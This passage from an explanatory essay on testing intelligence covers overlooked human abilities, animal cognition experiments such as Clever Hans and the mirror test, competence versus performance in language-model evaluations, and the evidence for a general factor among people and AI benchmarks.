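The two remaining cases are harder to classify because the missing ability may be a form of intelligence or just knowledge of a subject. *A Day at the Races*, a 1986 study by Stephen Ceci and Jeffrey Liker, found that regular racegoers, some with low IQ scores, used very complex reasoning to pick winners. In the study, 14 expert and 16 less expert men compared pairs of horses in 50 made-up races. The experts weighed several factors together, so the importance of a horse's speed could depend on other facts about the race. Both groups had an average IQ of about 100.

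Reasoning about many interacting factors would count as intelligence under most definitions. If the finding is right, IQ tests missed this ability because they use short, unfamiliar puzzles, while these men had years of practice with one kind of problem. A follow-up by Ceci, Rosenblum and de Bruyn, *A day at the stock market*, found that such knowledge does not transfer to unfamiliar situations until someone points out the similarities, so the skill seems closely tied to its subject.

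The sample also had only 30 people, so even a measured correlation of zero is compatible with a true correlation of about 0.35. The result may depend on who goes to the races, too. Neuroscience News' *Men With Higher IQ More Likely to Bet on Horse Racing* reports a study of military test scores in which men with higher IQs, especially in the numerical part, were more likely to bet on horses. Men with lower scores who keep betting for years may therefore be unusually good at it. In that case, a sample of keen racegoers would understate the link between IQ and skill.

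In a study reported in 2001, Robert Sternberg and colleagues tested 85 children aged 12 to 15 in a rural Kenyan village on their knowledge of local herbal medicines. Most of the children had parasitic infections, so the knowledge was useful. Their scores had either almost no correlation or a negative one with their scores on conventional tests of ability and school achievement, even after the researchers allowed for family wealth and status.

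Conventional tests exclude this knowledge by definition, since a test meant for children everywhere cannot include questions about plants in one village. But a negative correlation can be explained without a separate kind of intelligence. Some families may put their effort into schooling and others into traditional skills, and children learn more of what they spend time on. A stronger test would give children equal time to learn about unfamiliar plants and measure how quickly they learn.

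### Gardner's and Sternberg's wider definitions

Howard Gardner and Sternberg each proposed a broader definition in response to such gaps. In *Frames of Mind* (1983), Gardner treated an intelligence as an ability to solve problems or make things that a culture values. The book described seven: linguistic, logical-mathematical, musical, bodily-kinesthetic (control of one's movements), spatial, interpersonal (understanding other people) and intrapersonal (understanding oneself). Gardner later added an eighth, for recognizing and classifying things in nature. To qualify, an ability had to do well on several criteria, such as whether brain damage can impair it separately and whether some people are prodigies in it. Correlations among test scores were only one of the criteria.

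Sternberg divided intelligence into analytical, creative and practical parts, and thought that ordinary tests measured mainly the analytical part. Practical intelligence depends on tacit knowledge, which people pick up from experience without being taught. To measure it, Sternberg and colleagues described a problem at work, such as how a new manager might win the trust of a department, and listed possible responses. People rated each response, and scored well if their ratings were similar to experts' ratings. In 2000 Sternberg and colleagues claimed that practical intelligence was distinct from the general factor (*g*) and predicted success at least as well as *g* did.

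In 2006, Beth Visser, Michael Ashton and Philip Vernon gave 200 adults two tests for each of Gardner's eight intelligences and found a large shared factor. Tests of language, logic, space, nature and understanding other people were strongly related to this factor, and tests of bodily skill much less so. Gardner objected that the tests relied too heavily on language and logic, so people good at those would do well on all of them. That is a fair objection, and Messick's science test written in difficult prose had the same problem. But Gardner's theory remains in a weak position until someone builds better tests and shows that the correlations disappear.

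Linda Gottfredson published a long critique of practical intelligence in 2003. She disputed, among other claims, the idea that *g* matters mainly in school. She pointed to a large body of research in which general ability also predicted performance at work, especially in complex jobs, and helped people cope with everyday tasks. People who claimed that *g* was merely academic had ignored most of this research.

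Gottfredson also found far too little evidence for a general practical intelligence. Sternberg's group had studied only a few occupations, often with small samples, and had emphasized favorable results over unfavorable ones. Many participants were students at selective universities or people who had already succeeded in a demanding career. Such people mostly have high IQs, so IQ distinguishes poorly between them. Another test will therefore seem more independent of IQ, and more useful, than it would in the general population.

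Frank Schmidt and John Hunter had already argued in 1993 that tacit knowledge is simply job knowledge, which people gain through experience, and gain faster if they have higher general ability. In their view, a tacit-knowledge test can help an employer choose a manager without measuring a new kind of intelligence. Sternberg answered Gottfredson by defending the wider research program, which also covered analytical and creative abilities and included studies in schools. That research may support a broader approach to teaching, but it does not show that someone with good practical judgment in one occupation would also have it in another.

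### How well do mental tests predict success?

Conventional tests do measure something that matters outside the testing room. In 2015 Bettina Roth and colleagues combined 240 samples, totalling more than 105,000 school pupils, and estimated a correlation of 0.54 between intelligence and grades. Intelligence therefore accounts for about 29% of the variance in grades, which is the square of the correlation. This is a strong result by the standards of psychology, but it leaves most of the variation unexplained.

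Lubinski and Kell describe how researchers followed more than 2,000 people who had been in the top 1% of general ability at age 13, and divided them into quarters by their SAT scores. More than 25 years later, the top quarter's odds of achieving each of five outcomes, including earning a doctorate and obtaining a patent, were between about 2.3 and 5 times those of the bottom quarter. This counts against the popular belief that extra ability stops mattering above a certain IQ.

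Estimates of how well intelligence tests predict job performance have fallen. In 1998 Schmidt and Hunter put the correlation between general mental ability and job performance at 0.51, a figure that defenders of the tests quoted for decades. Much of the disagreement concerns a statistical adjustment. An employer can compare test scores with performance only for the people it hired, who may be more alike than the applicants were, so researchers adjust the correlation upward. In 2022 Paul Sackett and colleagues argued that earlier studies had often adjusted it too much, and lowered the estimate to 0.31. They put the correlation for structured interviews, in which every applicant gets the same questions, at 0.42. A later analysis by Sackett's group, using only studies from this century, gave 0.22 for general ability. Some personnel psychologists still defend larger adjustments.

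A correlation of 0.31 accounts for about 10% of the variance in job performance, and one of 0.22 for about 5%. That can still be useful to an employer who hires thousands of people, but it leaves a lot of room for abilities, habits and knowledge the test does not measure. These studies usually measure performance by supervisors' ratings, and supervisors may overlook things too, so a low correlation is not entirely the test's fault.

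### Which cases survive the replies?

Rarity and a high cutoff are enough to explain why Terman missed the laureates, so their exclusion is not evidence that his test omitted an ability. The racetrack study remains unresolved because a sample of 30 could easily fail to detect a correlation of 0.3, which is about what researchers now find between mental tests and performance in ordinary jobs. The Kenyan children had valuable knowledge that conventional tests did not measure, but the study does not show that they had a separate practical intelligence. The Kpelle case supports only a limited conclusion, that testers have good reason to ask people what they think a task requires before concluding that they cannot do it.

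Spatial ability is the best-supported case of an ability overlooked because of how intelligence was defined. Spatial scores improved predictions that already used mathematical and verbal scores, so their predictive value does not come only from a factor shared with those scores. The main uncertainty is the practical effect of selecting students for spatial ability. Follow-up studies can show that spatially able students were more likely to become engineers, but not how many more would have done so if a talent search had picked them.

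Street arithmetic is the best-supported case of a test's form hiding an ability. Gottfredson's objections do not apply to it, because explaining why children can multiply in a market but not on paper does not require a new kind of intelligence. A teacher who saw only the written results would start many of these children on arithmetic they already do every day at work.

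## Why can a capable animal or machine fail a test designed for people?

The market children in Recife and Delhi could do sums at work that they got wrong on paper. A test can mislead even more when the animal or machine taking it has a different body, senses or way of computing from the people who wrote it. Psychologists who study animals have struggled with this problem for more than a century. Some discovered abilities by changing a test, while others credited animals with abilities that better experiments later ruled out. AI researchers now draw on both the discoveries and the mistakes.

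### Gibbons, elephants and mirrors

In one common test of animal intelligence, an animal has to pull a string to bring food within reach. Gibbons, the small apes of Southeast Asia, did badly at this when the strings lay on a flat surface. Their long, hooked fingers work well for swinging from branches but poorly for picking up thin objects. They also usually hold on to a support with one hand, as *Captive gibbons (Hylobatidae) use different referential cues in an object-choice task* notes, which leaves only the other for the test. In 1967 Benjamin Beck raised the strings, and his gibbons solved the problems. Gibbons also find it easy to pull a hanging rope. Kopsch and Geissmann (2023), in *A cooperation experiment with white-handed gibbons (Hylobates lar)*, report that three gibbons at a Swedish zoo pulled one for food in more than 90% of trials.

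String-pulling tests can suit very different animals if the scorer looks only at whether the animal gets the food. In *String-pulling in the Goffin's cockatoo (Cacatua goffiniana)*, seven of 12 Goffin's cockatoos got the food on their first try by pulling with their beaks. Galahs, another kind of cockatoo, pull with their feet. A scorer who accepted only one of these techniques would have given a whole species a failing score.

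Elephants had puzzled researchers because they use tools often but did poorly on problems that require a sudden solution without trial and error. In *Insightful Problem Solving in an Asian Elephant* (2011), Foerder, Galloway and colleagues tested three elephants at the National Zoo in Washington. None of them used a stick to reach fruit, although they used the sticks to scratch themselves and hit the walls. The researchers then hung fruit overhead and left something to stand on at some distance from it. For six sessions Kandula, a seven-year-old male, did not use his plastic cube to reach the fruit. In the seventh he rolled it under the fruit, put his front feet on it and reached up. He later fetched the cube when it was out of sight in a passageway, and used a tractor tire when the cube was gone.

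Foerder and colleagues think the sticks interfered with the elephants' senses. An elephant finds food by smell and touch with the tip of its trunk, which it has to curl to hold a stick. This explanation is sensible, but it doesn't explain why the two females never moved the tub they were given to stand on in 28 sessions, since a tub leaves the trunk free. One of them, Kandula's mother, had moved objects and stood on them to reach things several times in her youth, so her failure is weak evidence that she could not do it. Researchers also disagree about what to call Kandula's success. *The irreconcilability of insight* collects definitions of "insight" from animal studies, and some require only a sudden solution while others require the animal to imagine the solution first.

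The mirror test is hard to adapt for other species because changing it may change what it measures. In 1970 Gordon Gallup put dye on the faces of anesthetized chimpanzees. When they woke and saw a mirror, they touched the marks, which many psychologists took as a sign of self-awareness. The test suits an animal that relies on sight, has hands and cares about a spot on its face. Kopsch and Geissmann cite studies with conflicting results for gibbons.

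In 2019 Masanori Kohda and colleagues reported that three of four cleaner wrasse, small reef fish that eat parasites off other fish, passed the mirror test. The researchers injected a brown mark under the skin of the throat, where a fish can see it only in a mirror, and the fish scraped their throats against the tank. Skeptics, including Gallup, doubted that this showed self-recognition. In a follow-up in 2022, all 14 new fish scraped at brown marks, but only when there was a mirror, and they did not scrape in response to seeing another marked fish. They ignored blue and green marks, perhaps because only the brown ones look like parasites. Kohda and colleagues concluded that scientists must revise either their view of self-awareness in animals or their trust in the test.

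For dogs, which depend more on smell, Alexandra Horowitz replaced the mirror with canisters of urine in a 2017 study. Dogs spent longer sniffing their own scent mixed with another odor than either one alone, so they evidently noticed the change. But a dog might notice a change in any familiar smell, so the result is weaker evidence that it recognizes the scent as its own. The canisters may therefore test a different ability from the mirror, whereas raising the string for gibbons plainly kept the original problem.

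### Fair comparisons

Researchers call a comparison species-fair if no participant faces an extra obstacle unrelated to the ability being tested. Identical conditions do not guarantee this, because a string on the floor is much harder for a gibbon to pick up than for a monkey with nimble fingers. *Principles of Animal Cognition for LLM Evaluations* (Rane et al., 2025) advises researchers to fit the test to the organism and not judge it by tasks it is unsuited to.

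The primatologist Frans de Waal coined "anthropodenial" for a refusal to see humanlike traits in other animals or animal-like traits in people. The philosopher Cameron Buckner's term "anthropofabulation" (2013) describes a subtler mistake, defining an ability by how people do it and then exaggerating how well they do it. For example, someone might say that a chimpanzee doesn't understand what others know because it relies on cues such as where they are looking. People rely on the same cues most of the time, so they would often fail by this standard too.

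### Clever Hans and the case for caution

A horse called Clever Hans became famous in Germany in the early 1900s for doing arithmetic, telling the time and naming the composers of musical pieces, all by tapping a hoof. Observers suspected a trick, but Hans could perform without his trainer, and an official study in 1904 concluded that his abilities were real. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst then found that Hans succeeded only when he could see the questioner's face and the questioner knew the answer. Hans was watching for tiny changes of expression that told him when to stop tapping. Pfungst could not suppress them in his own face even when he tried. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, tells the story in *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*.

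The public credited the horse with arithmetic, which he could not do, and overlooked his skill at reading faces, which few people would have thought to test.

In 1894, the British psychologist Conwy Lloyd Morgan proposed that researchers should not explain an animal's action by a higher mental ability if a lower one would explain it. This rule, known as Morgan's canon, is easy to misuse, because researchers can treat the simplest explanation as proven when nobody has tested it. Morgan later added that the higher explanation is acceptable when there is independent evidence that the animal has the ability.

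Two experiments described by Rane and colleagues show why a high score needs checking. In the 1960s, chimpanzees learned to pick the picture that matched one they had just seen, and got more than 90% right. Further tests showed that they had memorized 17 separate rules about which picture to choose instead of learning to match. Pigeons did something similar with a set of 24 pictures, but switched to a general rule when the set grew to as many as 768. Researchers who tested only the small set would have underestimated what pigeons can learn.

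Researchers can take many years to check a result with proper controls. In 2007 researchers reported that babies preferred a puppet that helped another up a hill to one that pushed it down. In 2012 a rival group noticed that the climbing puppet bounced at the top after being helped, and found that babies chose whichever puppet was paired with the bouncing. The lead researcher of the first study replied with new experiments in 2015. Mitchell reports that a much larger replication by 37 laboratories in 2024 found no significant preference for the helper.

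### Why a language model may fail despite its ability

Millière and Rathkopf (2026), in *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, argue that AI researchers usually apply the distinction between competence and performance in only one direction. Researchers ask whether a good score shows real ability but accept a bad score as proof that the ability is missing. Millière and Rathkopf call the second habit auxiliary oversight because it overlooks causes of failure unrelated to the ability being tested. The three causes they describe are the demands of the task, limits on computation, and interference between mechanisms inside the model.

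#### Task demands

Jennifer Hu and Michael Frank (2024) studied task demands with grammar tests. A researcher can test a language model's grammar by asking it which sentence is better, "Every child has studied" or "Every child have studied." Because the model assigns a probability to any string of words, the researcher can also compare the probabilities of the two sentences directly, without asking a question. Hu and Frank found that models often did better on the direct comparison, and that the difference was greatest for small models. Answering the question takes an extra skill, because the model has to follow an instruction and judge the grammar of the sentences.

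Whether this failure counts against the small models depends on what the test is meant to measure. If it is sensitivity to grammar, the models' probabilities are the better measure. But someone who wants a proofreader also needs the extra skill, because the model has to point out the mistake.

Unequal preparation can also distort a comparison. Yair Lakretz and colleagues (2022) tested people and models on sentences with clauses inside other clauses, such as "The keys that the man beside the cars holds are rusty," where "are" has to agree with "keys." People did better. But as Andrew Lampinen pointed out in 2023, the people had received instructions, training and feedback, while the models had received none. When Lampinen put a few examples in the prompt, models did as well as people or better, even on sentences with deeper nesting than the people had faced. The examples may have taught the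 models about the sentences as well as explaining the task, but the people's training may have done the same, so Lampinen's comparison is still fairer.

The dispute over letter analogies is harder to settle. In these puzzles, if abc changes to abd, then pqrs should change to pqrt. In 2023 Taylor Webb, Keith Holyoak and Hongjing Lu reported that GPT-3, a model from 2020, beat people on three of four analogy benchmarks and came close on the other. Martha Lewis and Mitchell then tested people and GPT models on puzzles with invented alphabets. In an alphabet that runs x, y, l, k, w, b, f, z, if xyl changes to xyk, then wbf should change to wbz. People solved these puzzles about as well as the ordinary ones, but the GPT models did much worse, and Lewis and Mitchell concluded that the models lacked a general ability to reason by analogy.

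Taylor Webb's group replied that the new puzzles require counting through an unfamiliar alphabet, which the models did badly, and that a version of GPT-4 that could write and run code solved them. Millière and Rathkopf add that people also have to keep track of positions, but find this easier because they can look back at the printed alphabet. The changed alphabets showed that the models' skill was fragile, which matters to anyone who relies on it, but the success with code suggests that the weak part was the counting.

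A failure by GPT-3 or GPT-4 is poor evidence about what a model can do today. The weakness did outlast GPT-3, since Claire Stevenson and colleagues (2026) found that children easily extended letter analogies to Greek letters and symbols, while models from 2024 did not. But current models usually reason at length before they answer, and many can run code, so the obstacles in these disputes should matter much less to them.

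#### Limits on computation

A model can also fail because it stopped computing too soon. Older models answered at once unless the user asked them to think step by step, which often raised their scores on reasoning problems sharply. Millière and Rathkopf describe an experimental model that can repeat its internal processing before it answers. It had to complete a sentence about someone who put glow sticks in jars to make lamps, but had to buy larger jars because the ___ were too big. The same model favored "jars" with few repetitions and the correct answer, "glow sticks," with more.

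A lack of time can't excuse every failure, because with enough time a machine could solve many problems by trying every possible answer. A claim about what a model can do is therefore more useful if it includes the amount of computation allowed.

#### Interference between mechanisms

The best evidence for interference, the least familiar of the three causes, comes from small networks that learn to add as on a clock, where 9 + 5 = 2. Neel Nanda and colleagues found in 2022 that such a network first memorized the answers it had seen and then developed a general method. The memorized answers interfered with this method, so the network did badly on new sums until those answers faded. A tester who saw only the scores would have missed the method. These networks learned only one task, however, and it is unclear how often interference hides an important ability in a large model.

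### Getting the right answer in a different way

Millière and Rathkopf also criticize what they call mechanistic chauvinism, the assumption that a model lacks the real ability if it succeeds by a different method from people. Suppose a model learned a way of adding that no person uses, and it worked for any pair of numbers. It would be odd to deny that the model could add. A model that had only memorized a giant table of sums would not be able to add, because it would fail on any sum outside the table. On this view, researchers should judge a method by how well it generalizes, whether or not it resembles ours.

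*Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) requires a model to match human answers under human-like constraints, such as limited memory. This is reasonable if the model is supposed to explain how people think, since a model with perfect recall would be a poor explanation of someone who forgets things. The requirement is less relevant to someone who only wants to know what the model can do.

In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) examined how AI models solved puzzles as well as how they scored. They used ConceptARC, a set of 480 puzzles built around simple ideas such as "inside and outside." Each puzzle shows a few colored grids before and after a change, and the solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. The team gave the puzzles to three models from 2025, both as images and as text in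 which numbers stood for colors. They also asked each model to state its rule, and judged whether it was the one the designers had intended.

In one puzzle, the correct rule was to remove the top and bottom objects, and Claude Sonnet 4 stated that rule. Gemini 2.5 Pro instead sorted the objects by size, then by the number that stood for their color, and removed the first two. Its rule fit the examples but gave the wrong answer on the new grid.

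The table shows the results when the models could also run code.

| Model | Correct grids, text | Share of those with an unintended or wrong rule | Correct grids, images | Intended rules, images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 75.6% | about 27% | 29.2% | 40.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55.0% | about 19% | 6.9% | 14.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.4% | about 27% | 5.8% | 23.5% |

Accuracy overstated the models' ability to do the intended kind of reasoning when they were given text, and understated it when they were given images. With images, Gemini stated the intended rule four times as often as it produced the right grid, partly because the models had trouble determining the grids' size.

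People, who saw the puzzles as images, solved 73% of them. It would be anthropofabulation to assume that people would get nearly all of these easy puzzles right and mark the models down for falling short. Only about 7% of people's correct answers came with an unintended or wrong rule, but this comparison is uncertain because the team could not classify the rules behind about another 19%. If all of those rules were unintended or wrong, the human figure would be about 26%, close to o3's. That is unlikely, since some people probably just explained themselves badly, but the true gap could be smaller than the reported one.

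Preferring the intended rule may itself be mechanistic chauvinism. Beger and colleagues do not call the unintended rules incorrect, and they concede that people might use the same shortcuts if they saw numbers instead of colors. The better objection to a rule based on color codes is that it should fail when someone changes the codes. The team's preliminary experiments on the related ARC-AGI benchmarks suggest that models depend too much on the standard color codes. Newer models get higher scores on such puzzles, as Gemini 3 Pro did on ARC-AGI-1, but a higher score alone does not show which rules a model uses.

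### Rules for testing unfamiliar minds

In 2026 Mitchell published six principles for testing the mental abilities of AI models, drawn from research on babies and animals:

- Watch for your own tendency to see human qualities in animals and machines.
- Doubt every explanation, including your own, and design controls that could rule it out.
- Vary the questions to see whether the ability holds up.
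- Ask how the system reaches its answers.
- Separate competence from performance.
- Study the failures, and publish negative results.

An animal or machine may have the ability being tested but fail because the test also requires other abilities. There is a well-known precedent in research on babies. Jean Piaget noticed that babies under about nine months do not search for a toy hidden under a cloth, and concluded that they do not know it still exists. Later researchers argued that younger babies do know, but may forget the toy or be unable to coordinate the movements needed to get it.

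Rane and colleagues propose five principles that are close to the last five on Mitchell's list. They also suggest a useful way to describe abilities. Adult meerkats give injured prey to pups that are too young to hunt, and do so less as the pups grow. Biologists call this "functional" teaching because it works like teaching, whether or not the adults know what the pups have yet to learn. Similarly, a researcher could say that a language model has a functional understanding of other minds if it passes the tests, and leave open how it passes them.

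Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025) argue in *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* that researchers should stop giving AI systems tests designed for people. *Thinking beyond the anthropomorphic paradigm benefits LLM research* (2026) likewise lists the use of human benchmarks among five assumptions that may hold the field back. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), from Google DeepMind, proposes giving people and AI systems the same broad set of tasks, but warns that the quirks of a task can raise or lower anyone's score. Shared tasks seem hard to avoid if the question is whether a machine can match people. Tests made for AI are better for finding out how a particular model works or where it will fail. Both kinds of test start from an ability that someone already suspects, so finding abilities nobody has thought of is a separate problem.

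### When does excusing a failure become unfalsifiable?

An excuse for failing a test is worth taking seriously if an experiment could show it to be wrong. Beck attributed the gibbons' failure to the flat surface, and he would have had to give up that explanation if raising the strings had not helped. Taylor Webb's group similarly risked being wrong when they attributed the models' failures to counting and gave a model the means to count.

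Researchers do not always test their explanations for an animal's failure. In the 1960s, researchers looking for an animal to send into space found that gibbons needed about 1,500 more trials than baboons to learn to press a key when they heard a tone. Animals that failed received an electric shock, and the researchers suspected that gibbons were fairly indifferent to it. They may have been right, but the program dropped gibbons instead of trying another incentive.

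In Kopsch and Geissmann's main experiment, two gibbons had to pull separate ropes at the same time to get food, and no pair managed it in 66 sessions. But none of the gibbons had passed the second stage of training, in which one animal had to pull two rope ends together. They may have failed because they didn't understand the apparatus, and more failures on the same test would not have ruled that out.

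Test conditions affect how strongly a failure counts as evidence that a model lacks an ability. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a tester thinks there is a 50% chance that a model has the ability. Under poor conditions, a model with the ability fails 60% of the time and a model without it fails 95% of the time, so one failure lowers the chance only to 39%. If better conditions cut the capable model's failure rate to 10% while the other rate stays the same, one failure lowers the chance to about 10%. An excuse for failure becomes unfalsifiable when its defenders insist that a capable model would probably have failed under every condition anyone tries, because no failure can then count for much.

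Changing a test until the subject passes is also risky, since each new version is another chance to succeed by luck or through a hint like the ones Hans used. A good control is to give the new version to a system known to lack the ability, which should still fail. Any help must also leave the subject to do the part being tested. A model that uses code to count letters still has to find the analogy, but a model that uses a calculator shows little about its own arithmetic.

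People who dismiss successes can make their position unfalsifiable too. Some critics hold that behavior is no evidence of a general mental ability in an AI system unless there is a theoretical reason to expect that ability, such as a connection between the system's words and things in the world. Rushing (2024), in *AI Safety Collides with the Overattribution Bias*, restates this rule in terms of probabilities and shows that it has the absurd consequence that failing a test would be evidence that the system has the feature the theory requires. Rushing recommends abandoning the rule and revising theories of cognition in light of what AI systems do.

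## Does a general factor make a narrow test good enough?

Every test leaves out some abilities, but an omission matters only if testing the missing ability would have changed the conclusion. If people who do well on the tested abilities also do well on the others, a short test can stand in for a long one, and the tester loses little by leaving the rest out. This is the most serious objection to worrying about overlooked abilities, and it rests on one of the most reliable findings in psychology, that scores on different mental tests tend to be positively correlated.

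### Spearman's claim

In 1904 the British psychologist Charles Spearman reported that English schoolchildren who did well in one subject tended to do well in others. Their results in classics, French, English and mathematics correlated positively with one another and with their ability to tell musical notes apart. Spearman explained this, as Boring later would, by a general factor (*g*) common to all the tasks plus a specific ability for each. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, notes that the pattern has held up across many tests, populations and cultures. One dimension typically accounts for 40–60% of the variance in people's scores.

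Spearman concluded that tests that correlate equally strongly with *g* measure it equally well, a principle he called the indifference of the indicator. On this view, a tester could use vocabulary, number series or rotating shapes, and most arguments about which tasks belong in the battery would be wasted effort.

Spearman seems to have been right that the choice of tasks matters little for measuring *g*, as long as the tasks are varied. In 2004, Wendy Johnson and colleagues compared three batteries that the same group of adults had taken, and found that the *g* factors from the three were almost identical. In 2008 they did the same with five batteries taken by 500 Dutch seamen. The correlations between the *g* factors were again at least 0.95, except for those involving the Cattell Culture Fair Test, one of which was 0.77. That test was the narrowest of the five, with four similar sets of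 visual puzzles.

The *g* factor also predicts grades and, less strongly, performance at work. On the view that measuring *g* is enough, a tester with a limited budget should measure it well and leave out other abilities.

### How much does a total reveal about an untested ability?

Spearman's model can be written in one line:

score = λ × g + s

Here λ is the test's loading, or its correlation with *g*, and s is the specific part of the score, which no other test shares. If the scores and *g* each have a variance of 1, s has a variance of 1 − λ².

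Suppose a battery has four tests, each with a loading of 0.8. Any two of them correlate at 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. Adding up the four scores gives 3.2 × g plus four specific parts, each with a variance of 0.36. The specific parts are unrelated, so they partly cancel out, while the contributions from *g* accumulate. The total has a variance of 3.2² + 4 × 0.36 = 11.68, and its correlation with *g* is

3.2 / √11.68 ≈ 0.94

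Four tests are therefore enough to measure *g* very well. The correlation between the total score and an ability outside the battery is 0.94 times that ability's loading on *g*. The table compares two such abilities, assuming that scores follow a bell curve.

| Loading of the untested ability | Correlation with the total | Variance the total predicts | Share of its top 10% who are also in the top 10% on the total |
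|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.75 | 56% | about 51% |
| 0.3 | 0.28 | 8% | about 21% |

By chance alone, the figure in the last column would be 10%. A tester who selected people by the total would find about half of those who excel at the first ability, but only about one in five of those who excel at the second.

Adding more tests of the same kind hardly helps. With 40 tests instead of four, the total score correlates with *g* at 0.99, but it still predicts only 9% of the variance in the second ability. Even a perfect measure of *g* could do no better, because *g* correlates with the second ability at 0.3, and 0.3² is 0.09.

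The objection therefore holds only for abilities with high loadings. The four tests produce the same scores whether an untested ability's loading is high or low, so researchers can't infer the loading from those scores. They have to measure the ability at least once in people who also take the other tests, as they did for spatial ability.

Most psychologists now use a more complicated model than Spearman's. In 1993 John Carroll reanalyzed hundreds of earlier studies and arranged abilities in a hierarchy, with *g* at the top, broad abilities such as reasoning and acquired knowledge in the middle, and narrow skills at the bottom. Under this model, a battery's total score can predict an untested skill better than *g* alone would if one of the tests draws on the same broad ability. But a battery that leaves out a whole broad ability will probably predict every skill under that ability poorly.

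### Thomson's alternative

Another British psychologist, Godfrey Thomson, showed in 1916 that Spearman's pattern could arise without a general factor. He used dice to generate artificial test scores and got the same kind of correlations. Thomson suggested that the mind contains many small processes and that each task draws on a sample of them. Two tests would then correlate because their samples overlap.

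Suppose there are 1,000 independent processes of equal importance, and each test uses a random 640 of them. Any two tests will share about 410 processes, and 410 out of 640 gives a correlation of 0.64. Spearman's model gives the same correlation for two tests with loadings of 0.8. An ability outside the tests that uses only 90 of the processes would correlate with each test at about 0.24, which is what Spearman's model gives for an ability with a loading of 0.3. Since both theories fit these correlations, researchers can't use them to tell which theory is right.

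In 2006 Han van der Maas and colleagues proposed another explanation, that abilities help one another grow, as when a larger vocabulary makes it easier to learn from books. Krakauer separates psychometric *g*, a statistical summary of scores, from psychological *g*, a real capacity that causes them, and Thomson's theory requires only psychometric *g*.

Someone who wants to predict people's scores can mostly ignore this dispute, but it matters a great deal for machines. If *g* is a single capacity that every mental task requires, a machine with enough of it should be good at everything. If *g* comes from overlapping processes, it depends on how the test-takers do the tasks, and a machine may do them differently. For example, a chess program can beat every grandmaster without being able to read a menu or follow a conversation, which nearly all people who play at that level can do.

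A loading therefore describes a population of test-takers as well as a task. People have similar brains, and most of those psychologists test have been to similar schools, but AI developers can raise one ability by paying for the right training data. Most people do almost perfectly on certain visual puzzles but little better than guessing on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, while many models have done the opposite. No single ranking could describe both groups, so researchers have to look for a general factor in AI models separately.

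### Is there a general factor among AI models?

Language models show a strong general factor on the usual benchmarks. In 2024 David Ilić and Gilles Gignac analyzed 591 models on 12 benchmarks and found that a general factor accounted for about 66% of the variance. They preferred to call it achievement rather than intelligence because it looked more like acquired knowledge than an ability to solve new problems.

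Krakauer collected scores for 39 models, released between 2019 and 2025, on 14 benchmarks. More than half of the scores were missing, so the main analysis covers only 19 models and five benchmarks: general knowledge (MMLU), school arithmetic (GSM8K), competition mathematics (MATH), short programming problems (HumanEval) and the hardest part of GPQA. Krakauer used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted total of the scores that captures the most variation. This total, called the first component, accounted for 90% of the variance, well above the usual figure for people.

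Part of that figure comes from progress over time. Benchmark scores increase with a model's release date, so they correlate with each other, just as height and vocabulary correlate strongly among children aged 4 to 14 because both increase with age. After Krakauer removed a straight-line time trend from each benchmark, the first component still accounted for 77%. Krakauer then shuffled the scores 10,000 times to see how large a component chance could produce. The first component was far larger than that, but the second was not.

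Time is therefore not the whole explanation, and the result is good evidence that models strong on one of these five benchmarks tend to be strong on the others. This pattern may still reflect shared training data, since developers use much of the same internet text.

The "fall" in Krakauer's title is less certain. The first component accounted for 92% of the variance among seven models released between March 2023 and March 2024, and 77% among seven released over the next six months. Krakauer attributes the drop to companies building more specialized models, which is plausible, but seven models are too few to be sure.

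Krakauer also subtracted the first component from the scores and found mostly negative correlations among the remainders, which he interprets as a sign of trade-offs between abilities. But these negative correlations come largely from the subtraction itself. When five benchmarks contribute about equally to a component, the remainders have to add up to nearly zero, so their average correlation will be about −0.25 whatever the models are like. Krakauer's average was −0.24. The positive correlations that remained in two pairs, mathematics with graduate science and school arithmetic with programming, may still be meaningful.

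The number of factors depends on which models and benchmarks researchers include. In 2023 Ryan Burnell and colleagues found three factors (reasoning, comprehension and language modeling) in the results of 29 models on 27 tasks. When Krakauer added a sixth benchmark, a harder version of MMLU, only nine models had complete scores. The first component then accounted for about 62% of the variance, and the programming benchmark's weight fell from 0.45 to 0.20. Many recent models get nearly full marks on that benchmark, which may explain some of the drop.

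All of these benchmarks are text-based, and most resemble exams. A strong factor among them is a reason to expect a model that scores well to do well on another written exam. It is much weaker evidence that the model will notice when a customer is upset, because nobody has estimated how strongly that ability loads on the factor.

### Epoch AI's index

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, uses the correlations to build a practical tool. Its Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into a single scale of general capability. The method, which *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* sets out, gives each model a capability C and each benchmark a difficulty D and a slope a, and chooses the values that best fit the known scores:

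expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50% on it, and the benchmark's slope determines how quickly scores rise beyond that point. Epoch AI fixed the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. On this shared scale, researchers can compare two models that never took the same test, provided other models' results link them. This is an advantage over any single benchmark, because benchmarks become too easy within a few years.

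Epoch AI analyzed how well benchmarks agree and found that the index's correlations with its component benchmarks ranged from 0.46 to 0.96, with a median of 0.90. At the lowest correlation, the index accounts for only about a fifth of the variance in one of its own components. The correlations are also based on few observations. Epoch AI points out that they are higher for benchmarks with sparse results spread over a long period, because models released years apart differ on almost any task.

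The group warns in its FAQ that highly specialized models may get low scores even if they are very capable in their own field. The index's design makes it likely to overlook such a model's ability.

Benchmark scores also show signs of a second dimension. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* describes one large component and a smaller one of borderline significance. Models that score high on the smaller one are good at agentic tasks, in which they take a series of actions with tools, but bad at vision and mathematics. The title refers to Anthropic's Claude models, which tend to have this profile. By construction, the second component is unrelated to the first, so a model's general score doesn't predict its score on the second.

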